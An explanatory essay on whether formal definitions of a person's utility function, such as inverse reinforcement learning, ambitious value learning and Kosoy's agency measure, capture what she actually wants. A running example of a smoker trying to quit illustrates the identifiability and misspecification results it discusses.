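# Whether formal definitions of a human's utility function capture what that person wants

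## What would it mean to define a person's utility function?

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes that a person or other agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists have long used such functions to describe choice. AI researchers are also interested in them because a machine that had a person's utility function could search for the actions that score highest on it and so, in theory, serve that person better than she could serve herself. Researchers in several programmes are therefore trying to define mathematically what it means for a person to have one utility function rather than another. Such a definition can be exact and still pick out a function that has little to do with what the person wants.

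### Preferences, rewards and policies

Take a woman who smokes every day, says she wants to stop, and has paid for a programme to help her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. When the smoker says she would rather have a year without cigarettes than another year with them, she reports a preference. A utility function assigns a number to each option in her whole ranking, such as 0 for smoking as she does now, 1 for stopping, and something in between for smoking only at weekends. It can assign numbers to single outcomes or to entire histories, meaning everything that happens over time.

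A reward function scores single steps, for example so many points for today's cigarette and so many off for tomorrow's cough. The sum of the rewards gives the utility of the history, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards of today and the days after, the sum is

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a cigarette brings a reward of 5 today and reduces the reward on every later day by 1. With a discount factor of γ, the later losses add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 1 when γ is 0.5. Smoking is therefore worse than abstaining for a patient person and better for an impatient one, even though their rewards are the same. So to infer a smoker's rewards from her choice to smoke, we have to know or guess how she discounts the future.

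A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation it could meet, including ones that never arise. The smoker's policy covers what she does after breakfast and what she would do if a packet cost a week's wages. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before seeing the evidence. The smoker's prior includes the 40% chance of success she gives the stop-smoking programme on the day she signs up.

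Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A very short program can output a million zeros, while a list of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the list itself. Description length matters for defining a utility function because nearly any behaviour fits some utility function if the function can be arbitrarily contrived. Mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's agency measure, which scores how well an observer can read a policy as the pursuit of some goal, therefore penalises complicated goals.

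### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Choosing under uncertainty requires knowing how far apart outcomes are in utility, as well as how they rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with two pairs of outcomes, one with utilities 2 and 4 and the other with utilities 0 and 5. If a fair coin decides the outcome within each pair, the average utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair is better. But if the numbers record only order, the 5 could be replaced with a 10, which would raise the second pair's average to 5 and make it the better one.

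Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, measured those distances with lotteries. Offer the smoker a choice between weekend-only smoking for certain and a lottery that ends in stopping with probability p and in smoking as now otherwise. Raise p from zero until she no longer minds which of the two she gets. If that happens at 0.6, weekend smoking lies six tenths of the way up her scale, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The endpoints are arbitrary: put 10 and 60 in place of 0 and 1, and weekend smoking scores 40, which carries the same information. (For the same reason nobody can add her utility to her sister's without some further assumption about how the two scales line up.)

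This procedure assumes that she values a lottery at the average of its prizes. The theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on her preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if she ranks M between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
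- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she still prefers L when each comes mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

If all four conditions hold, there is a function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of u over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Conversely, anyone who maximises the expectation of some function satisfies the four conditions.

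The theorem applies only if a person's preferences meet its conditions, and the proof gives no reason to think that the smoker's preferences, or anybody else's, do. Psychologists have found many cases where people's preferences don't. Philosophers argue that people *ought* to satisfy the conditions, and their best-known argument is the money pump. A woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and come back to the item she started with, minus the money. Even if we accept this argument in full, it shows only that she has gone wrong somewhere. It doesn't determine which of the three preferences she should drop, and her utility function depends on that choice.

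Even when a person is perfectly consistent, a utility function that reproduces all her rankings may not capture what she wants. Leonard Savage later proved a related theorem that derives a person's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cautions that the derived functions need not match her actual beliefs and desires, and that a quite different formula may better describe how she makes up her mind.

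### From revealed preference to ambitious value learning

How plausible completeness is depends on what we mean by a preference. If a preference is a choice, completeness holds automatically, because the smoker either lights up or doesn't. If it is a judgement about which option is better, completeness may fail, because she may have no judgement about whether a calm year with cigarettes is better than an irritable year without them.

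Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately. He proposed using only comparisons, and preference became the basic notion, with utility as a way of representing it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to the mind. Under this approach, now known as revealed preference, one can check consistency from shopping receipts. Suppose the smoker buys the basket with cigarettes on a day when she could have afforded the basket with nicotine patches. If she buys the patches on another day when the cigarettes are within her budget, her choices are inconsistent, because no single strict ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases.

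Samuelson's programme was influential, but economists mostly kept the mental notion of preference. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan G. Isaac, Samuelson himself had come to accept by 1947 that axioms about choice and axioms about preference could complement each other. Most philosophers and decision theorists now hold that a preference is a judgement that explains choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists recent defenders of revealed preference, at least for empirical economics.

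Computer scientists revived the idea of inferring utility from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, given an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turned this into a game for a human and a robot, in which both receive the human's reward but the robot does not initially know it.

The most far-reaching version is ambitious value learning, in which an AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah presents this as a way to *define* good behaviour for an AI, and sets aside the problem of computing it. The definition can therefore assume unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including observations of what a person would do in simulated worlds with false memories. It is ambitious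 because it aims to exceed human performance. An AI that only imitates the smoker will also smoke, so to do better than she does, it needs an account of which of her actions are mistakes. Shah regards this as the main difficulty.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, contrasts the ambitious aim with a modest one in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow learner learns a person's current goals. For example, it would see that the smoker has an appointment on Tuesday and make sure she gets there. An ambitious learner learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. Christiano doubts that a unified "what I want" lies behind many of the questions an ambitious learner would have to settle, such as how to weigh what a person really wants to do against what she enjoys in the moment. But he also doubts that narrow learning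 will be enough in the end, because a clever enough machine will be able to make plans that nobody would have thought of, and those plans will need to be evaluated somehow.

In the discussion below the essay, Shah responded to a common objection, that people act in contradictory ways and so have no true utility function to learn. Shah argued that one can always rank all possible courses of action from best to worst and then find a function for which the best one is optimal. A reader replied that the ranking itself would consist of hard judgement calls, with no agreed standard for getting them right. Both points seem correct. It is easy to show that some function exists, but still difficult to decide which course of action is best.

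### Three candidates for what the person wants

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI could align with, from literal instructions to moral values. Three of them concern what a single person wants or needs. Revealed preferences are the ones her behaviour shows. Informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Interests are what is objectively best for her. More broadly, a definition of a person's utility function could describe what drives her behaviour, what she would endorse, or what is good for her.

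The choice often hardly matters because all three agree, as when the smoker takes an umbrella on a wet morning. But they can disagree completely about cigarettes. On most days she behaves like someone who wants twenty, and an AI that served whatever drives her behaviour would keep her supplied. If she thought it over calmly, knowing the medical facts, she might settle on a single cigarette with her sister on Sundays. Her doctor, thinking of what is good for her, would recommend none.

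Her behaviour includes paying for the programme as well as smoking, so a function that fits all of it has to account for both. She may also tell the doctor that she wants to stop simply because the doctor asked, without endorsing that goal. For similar reasons, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes stated preferences (what a user reports) from deep preferences (what would best satisfy the user's values and commitments). And health is only one part of what is good for her. Gabriel's examples of the goods that make up a person's well-being include autonomy, so locking her cigarettes in a cupboard would make her worse off in that respect even if it worked.

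None of the three is a safe target. People make choices that harm them because of ignorance, addiction or steep discounting of the future, and Gabriel adds that people who have had little may come to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since someone may click on a link without gaining from it or valuing what it leads to. Young children's choices can also differ from what they want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point at one of two trays, knowing that they will get the treats from the *other* one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and receive two. A utility function fitted to their pointing would wrongly rank two treats above five.

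Endorsement seems to solve this problem, but it requires someone to correct the smoker's actual preferences to get her informed ones, and Gabriel observes that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. The correction may also change less than one hopes. If David Hume was right that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, a fully informed smoker could still want twenty cigarettes a day. Appealing to what is good for her would rule that out, but it requires a theory of well-being, which observing her cannot provide.

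The research programmes differ in which of these they claim to capture, and some claim more than one. Revealed preference theory, as Samuelson framed it, was only about choice. Welfare economists then treated the satisfaction of preferences as a measure of what is good for people, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people defend the view that satisfying just any preference amounts to well-being. Classical IRL looks for the reward that drives behaviour, while the cooperative version is also meant to lead the robot to maximise value for the human. Ambitious value learning uses behaviour as data to infer something closer to what people endorse. According to *What is narrow value learning?*, it tries to infer the criteria by which people judge situations to be good, which is a problem for truly new situations because people have not yet developed criteria for them.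 None of the AI programmes aims directly at what is good for a person, as distinct from what she wants. Developers tend to need a separate source for that. For example, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* recommends constraints that are not learned from the user, for cases where deep preferences differ from words and deeds.

A more recent criticism is that attempts to define a person's utility function rarely specify which preferences it should represent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that much of the AI safety literature treats preferences as a stable target to infer and then optimise, although people hold preferences at several layers and it is unclear which layer should have authority.

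*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes to call an AI aligned when it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated using the user's own beliefs. In Kosoy's proposed protocol, computational superimitation (COSI), the AI starts from the user's policy, which for Kosoy includes more than outwardly visible behaviour, and pursues the same goals significantly better. The utility function therefore comes from what drives the user. However, Kosoy justifies wanting such an AI by appealing to endorsement, on the grounds that a user with that utility function and those beliefs would be rational to choose this AI when deciding which one to run.

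The argument works if the function that best fits the user's policy is also the one she uses to make choices. For the smoker, this is in doubt. She would choose an AI in the same frame of mind as when she signed up for the programme. If the function that best fits her policy as a whole scores twenty cigarettes a day highly, she has good reason to reject the AI. Kosoy is aware that people may not be single agents with fixed goals, but she starts with the simplest model, one person with one utility function, and complicates it only when the theory gives her reason to.

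## What can inverse reinforcement learning tell from behaviour?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a machine searches for a policy that maximises reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to use IRL to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents goals.

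How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who only wants to copy a skill doesn't need the reward that motivated the demonstrator. A robot can learn to stack boxes from a warehouse worker without finding out whether he likes the work. But an AI meant to get the smoker what she wants needs the right reward.

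### From actions to rewards

The calculation begins with a Markov decision process without its rewards, which describes the world in which the person acts. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For the smoker, a state could record how many cigarettes she has left and how bad her cough is. Her actions are smoking and abstaining, and the transition function gives the probability that each will make her cough worse.

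The learning algorithm also needs a discount factor and a planner. The planner maps a reward function, which represents what the person wants, to a policy, which describes what she does. It contains all of her rationality and bias. IRL looks for a reward function that the planner would map to the policy she actually follows.

The simplest planner always picks the best policy. This assumption alone tells us little about which reward function a person has, because a reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good and so explains any behaviour, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. Ng and Russell chose among the candidate reward functions by looking for the one under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If a woman smokes on some mornings but not on otherwise identical ones, a perfectly optimal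 planner can explain her behaviour only if smoking and not smoking are exactly equal for her.

Most IRL methods therefore assume choices that are optimal apart from some noise. In the most popular version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted future rewards if she chooses as well as possible afterwards. The noise parameter β determines how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

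Suppose the smoker smokes on 90% of days. She is then nine times as likely to smoke as to abstain, so exp(β × the difference in value) must equal 9. With β = 1, the value of smoking is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. What she says doesn't enter the calculation. The formula also treats the one day in ten when she abstains as the slip, even if abstaining took her great effort.

The 2.2 is a difference in value, with future harm already subtracted, so we have to add the harm back to find the reward of the cigarette itself. In the earlier example, the harm was 9 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 with a discount factor of 0.5, so the cigarette's own reward would be 11.2 or 3.2. The calculation also requires a noise parameter, which the designer still sets by hand in most current Bayesian versions of IRL, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

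### What more observation can settle

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because the choice of zero and unit for the rewards doesn't affect the ranking of policies. So a wrong noise parameter doesn't matter if the Boltzmann planner is otherwise right. An observer who assumes the parameter is 2 when it is actually 1 will infer rewards half as large and get the same ranking.

Observing someone in different circumstances can remove another kind of ambiguity. Every morning at eleven the smoker goes outside for a cigarette with two colleagues. Watching more mornings like this won't show whether she wants the nicotine or the company, but watching her on a day when the colleagues are away might. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with showing that observers could remove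 all ambiguity of this kind if they saw optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments.

This matters because an AI will usually change the smoker's circumstances. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with any of the standard planners, a reward learned in one environment may pick out the wrong policies when the transition function or the discount factor changes. Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining observations from several environments narrows down the candidate rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses the environments in which to observe the person.

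More data will not help if the record leaves out something the person knew. A doctor who withholds a drug because the patient looks yellow will seem to be making a mistake if the file contains only blood pressure readings. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn that standard IRL can learn misleading rewards from such records. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions appear optimal.

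### When the planner is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer has the right planner, apart from its noise parameter, but nobody has an exact planner for a human being. Skalse and Abate worked out how far a person can depart from the assumed planner before the inference fails. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any departure can make it fail. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann planner, the inference preserves the full ranking of policies only when the error is in the noise parameter, but it still identifies the best policy as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. Many careless or distracted people meet that condition, but a woman who smokes on nine days out of ten, and would be right to stop, does not.

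Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far misspecification can move the learned reward from the true one. Their scale runs from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1. They proved that an error in the discount factor or the transition function, however small, can put the learned reward as far as 0.5 from the true one, at which distance the two are almost unrelated.

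A tiny error in the assumed discount factor, γ, can have a large effect. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from state s to state s′. Over a whole history the additions cancel, except for one term that depends only on the starting state. They therefore don't change the ranking of policies, and an observer can't tell from behaviour whether they are there. But they cancel only if future rewards are discounted by the same γ. Suppose the smoker's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. Let Φ be 1,000 when there are cigarettes in the house and 0 when there are none. Under the observer's assumption, a reward function that includes 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) fits her behaviour as well as one that doesn't. If an AI then plans with her real discount factor, 0.01Φ(s′) is left over, which is a reward of 10 for every day that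 ends with cigarettes in the house and could easily outweigh everything else she cares about.

Nobody would deliberately choose a reward function with terms of that size. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of candidates might avoid the result, provided that the set still contains the true reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too could construct tiny biases that led to huge errors, but only by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the points in the data. They also proved that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner if behaviour responds to reward in a suitably regular way. Roughly, this condition rules out a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla and switches to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Small errors in the planner led to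 small errors in the reward in simulated grid worlds and in a moon-landing game, for which they also used data from human players.

Skalse and Abate reply that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide, and leave their regularity condition mostly unexamined. The two sets of results are still compatible, since a nearly correct planner often gives a nearly correct reward but isn't guaranteed to in general.

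A planner without cravings is the wrong kind of model for the smoker, and adjusting its parameters won't fix that. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied errors of this sort with simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic or averse to losses. They used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. Treating a systematic bias as random noise could give worse results than keeping the prior. The observer did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if its strength was only roughly right. Some biased behaviour was more informative than rational behaviour. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way in traffic whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals it by starting to overtake.

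Irrationality therefore doesn't in itself prevent an observer from inferring what a person wants, if the observer knows what form it takes. Researchers have built planners that model several biases, including inconsistent discounting of the future. But as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, earlier work of this kind assumed that the person's policy stays fixed over time, which won't be true of a smoker halfway through a stop-smoking programme.

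*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors caused by limited data from errors caused by a wrong planner. With a wrong planner, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward's low training error does not guarantee low regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one.

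The 2026 work on active IRL also contains a positive theorem. If a person acts in every environment exactly as if she were pursuing a reward close to her true one, then using the learned reward to choose actions in a new environment gives results about as good as her own would be. The theorem covers someone who is slightly mistaken about her aim, but not a woman who wants to smoke no cigarettes and whose behaviour fits a reward for smoking twenty a day.

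### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose things for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an imagined person, Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes their taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes their taste and picks them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

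A common method of reward learning compares short stretches of behaviour and assumes that people choose between them based on the rewards they contain. If people also consider what each stretch leads to, the method learns the wrong reward, even with unlimited data. Marklund and colleagues proved that when the stretches are single steps, the learned reward for a state equals its long-run value plus a constant, so it doesn't distinguish means from ends.

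They illustrate the consequences with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it has only a small chance of succeeding at each step. Once out, the agent enters a state that is only a means, with a reward of −1. From there it can move to the end, which has a large reward, and then it returns to the common state. Suppose that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and that the end is worth 100. Cycling through the three states then earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward mistakenly gives the means 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, cycling earns about 1.03 per step and staying at the means earns 5. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay at the means forever, and its true average reward will be −1, the worst possible.

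The smoker may hate her programme's evening sessions and attend only because she hopes to stop smoking. An AI that assigned even a small reward to attendance itself could keep her going to sessions for the rest of her life. Marklund and colleagues proved the result only for their three-state example, but they expect similar failures wherever the goal state is hard to return to and the state that serves as a means to it is easy to stay in.

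The Boltzmann planner is less prone to this mistake because Q already includes future reward. But to work out how much of Alice's choice is about the future, the observer has to know what she *believes* vegetables will do for her. If she is wrong and the observer assumes she is right, the error will end up in the reward function the observer infers for her.

### Unlimited data

Since so much depends on the planner, it would help to learn the planner from data too. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties. Christiano argues that the problem is more fundamental, using what he calls the easy goal inference problem. As in ambitious value learning, computing power and data are unlimited, so we have a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.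 Christiano considers this problem wide open, and thinks it would remain very hard even for a simplified human making simple decisions in a toy universe.

More accurate prediction, which improves models in most of machine learning, can't show which of the table's entries are mistakes. The table is already perfectly accurate, and every way of dividing it into aims and mistakes predicts the same table. Christiano doubts that a model of human error would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He also suspects that a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for.

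Simple error models work in narrow domains, and Christiano gives the example of driving from one place to another. He doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems

Armstrong and Mindermann proved some of this mathematically. They also assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of some compatible pair, because the planner can be one that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

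Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The smoker wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour regardless.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The smoker wants to do exactly what she does.
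- The greedy planner and its reward, both negated. The smoker hates everything she does, and always picks the action she hates most.

All three reproduce her behaviour in every possible situation, so observing her in more environments can't rule any of them out. This makes unknown irrationality a worse source of ambiguity than not knowing whether she wants nicotine or company.

Drawing on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy an AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible. This follows from pairing each reward function with its negative. Suppose one function scores the smoker's best possible future at 1 and her worst at −1, and the AI brings about a future that scores 0.5. Its regret is 0.5. Under the negative of that function, the same future scores −0.5 and the best possible future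 scores 1, so the regret is 1.5. The two regrets always add up to 2, the greatest regret possible under either function, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The smoker's behaviour is compatible with both functions, so the AI cannot tell from it which one is correct.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that applying this rule to compatible pairs wouldn't select the sensible one. They measure simplicity by description length. Any compatible pair yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs is a program for the policy with a few lines added, so all three are close to the minimum.

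Simplicity is also an unreliable way to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Suppose the sensible account is that the smoker wants to be healthy and that cravings get in the way. A second account reverses the reward, so that she wants to be ill, and has the planner reverse any reward before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, and the description is hardly any longer. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a reward-planner pair for each extra bit, so even a few bits would favour the sensible account. But with a difference that small, the sensible account could be the longer one in another programming language.

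The argument is only semi-formal, partly because it depends on the choice of language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps for building the degenerate pairs have short programs. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

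They also only conjecture, with qualitative support, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong every bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and thousands of years of thought have produced no simple recipe for it. Even the same person may give different answers when the questions come in a different order.

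These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. If the smoker's brain contains something like a wish for health and a separate mechanism for craving, the shortest program for her behaviour may also contain them. Physicists could likewise treat the entire history of the universe as one enormous law, yet preferring simple laws seems to serve them well. This objection weakens the conjecture considerably but has less force against the result about opposites. It also assumes that the shortest program for a person divides into a planner and a reward. If the program has a dozen interacting parts instead, somebody still has to decide which of them represent what the person wants.

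*preferences as an instinctive stance*, an essay that builds on the theorems, is about attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, proposed treating things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what they will do. The shortest account of someone's behaviour may be excellent for prediction but useless for satisfying their preferences.

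Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which behaviour counts as error. No observation of behaviour can supply these assumptions. People must already share some of them, because the smoker's friends largely agree about which of her cigarettes are lapses, and the theorems apply to them as much as to a machine. Kosoy's agency measure also favours simple goals, so the same argument applies to it, though Kosoy has a reply.

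## How do agent-based definitions assign a utility function to a human?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems allow any planner, including one that always picks what the person hates most. Agent-based definitions are stricter because they specify in advance what it means to pursue a goal. For each possible goal, they measure how well a system's behaviour fits that description, then assign the system the goal with the best fit. They apply the same procedure to a human as to any other system.

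### Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure

Kosoy starts from a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, describe intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Their measure adds up the rewards that a policy π would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

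Here ν is an environment, K(ν) is its description length, and V(π, ν) is π's expected total reward there. As with other simplicity priors, each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, gets the highest score. It gives every computable environment a probability based on its simplicity and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it provides a standard of comparison.

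We can't use this measure to learn what a system wants, because the environment supplies the rewards. Orseau and Ring (2012) make this explicit when they write out the measure in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*. An animal that looks for food will score badly in an environment that rewards standing still, even if it is very good at finding food.

The score also depends heavily on the programming language used to measure description length. Changing the language changes description length by at most a constant, but no such limit holds for the score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, and that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave absurdly, such as by repeating one action forever because its prior makes it nearly certain that any other action leads to an inescapable hell.

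### Kosoy's agency measure

Kosoy's agency measure, also known as ADAM, searches over goals instead of taking one as given. An obvious way to do this is to look for a utility function and a prior under which the policy is optimal, but every policy passes that test, because some utility function rewards following exactly that policy. Kosoy therefore compares the complexity of the goal with the difficulty of achieving it. The tentative definition is:

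g(π) = max over (U, M) of [ min { K(π′) : E(U | M, π′) ≥ E(U | M, π) } − K(U, M) ]

U is a utility function over histories of actions and observations. M is a programming language that determines the agent's prior, since environments with shorter programs in M get higher probabilities. E(U | M, π) is the utility that someone with this prior would expect from following π. The minimum is the description length of the shortest policy π′ that does at least as well as π by that standard. K(U, M) is the description length of the utility function and the prior together. For each possible goal and set of beliefs, the formula measures how hard it is to do as well as π, subtracts the description length of the goal and beliefs, and keeps the highest result.

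Suppose an animal's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. The goal "seek food" and a suitable prior together take 50 bits. The shortest policy with at least as much expected food takes 900 bits, because 100 bits of the animal's policy describe habits that bring it no food, such as turning round before it lies down. The goal "seek food" therefore scores 900 − 50 = 850.

The goal "do exactly what this policy does" scores about 0. Describing it means describing the policy, which takes about 1,000 bits, and the only policy that does as well is the policy itself, which also takes about 1,000 bits. Since the formula takes the maximum over all goals, the animal's agency is still at least 850. It can't be much above 1,000, because π is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as π. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency.

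AIXI scores infinity, because no computable policy matches it. Kosoy conjectures that a policy generated at random will almost never score highly. Unlike the Legg–Hutter measure, the score changes by at most a constant when the language used to measure description length changes. That constant matters little for very high scores, but it could be large compared with the score of an actual animal or person.

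If 50 bits are enough to state the goal in the example, it seems that a short program could search all possible plans and choose the one that yields the most food. If the search routine takes 200 bits, the whole program takes 250. If that program finds at least as much food as the animal does, the score for "seek food" drops to at most 200, however clever the animal is. A reader of Kosoy's work objected more generally that a short program can specify an enormous time limit for its search, so a very capable agent may have a low score.

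Kosoy accepts the objection and regards the version that uses only description length as a toy model. A more realistic measure would also add the logarithm of computing time, so that a brute-force search over n bits adds roughly as much as storing n bits. If the search for food needed 2^700 steps, that would add 700 bits to the program's 250, and the total of 950 would exceed the policy's 900. All the figures in the example would then have to include computing time. Under this measure, an agent gets its score from doing something hard, whether it takes a lot of knowledge or a lot of calculation.

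### The degenerate pairs again

The example deals with one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, in which a person wants to do exactly what she does. They also described an indifferent planner with zero reward and a planner that always acts against its reward. Kosoy's formula doesn't include a separate planner, but we can still apply it to the corresponding utility functions. The table does this for the animal, using round numbers and assuming that the shortest policy, "do nothing", takes 5 bits.

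| Utility function | Its description length | Shortest policy that does at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek food | 50 | 900 | 850 |
| Do exactly what this policy does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Everything is equally good | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Avoid doing what this policy does | 1,000 | 5 | −995 |
| Avoid food | 50 | 5 | −45 |

If everything is equally good, every policy, including doing nothing, does as well as the animal's. If the animal hates everything it does, its behavior is as bad as possible by the animal's own standard, so any policy does at least as well.

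The last row matters most because simplicity alone could hardly distinguish a sensible goal from its opposite. Here "seek food" and "avoid food" are almost equally simple, but their scores differ by nearly 900 bits.

Kosoy presents this as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who, in Kosoy's reading, concluded that nobody can ascribe a utility function to a system from its policy alone. Their theorems still hold, because the formula's ≥ sign adds an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. It counts a policy as more goal-directed the harder it is for other policies to do at least as well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead proposes a measure under which a policy that does as badly as possible on a utility function can be just as goal-directed as one that does as well as possible, since neither result is likely to be an accident. The paper adds that giving a negative score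 to any policy that does worse than random would avoid this.

The normative assumption that agents try to achieve their goals rather than frustrate them is very weak, and few people would dispute it. It rules out an animal that hates food yet systematically eats it, but it doesn't tell us which of the animal's ordinary habits are mistakes.

### Recovering the utility function

Kosoy would find out what a system wants by taking the utility function that achieves the maximum in the formula, or the set of functions that come close to the maximum. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* begins with the simpler case in which the observer already knows the agent's prior.

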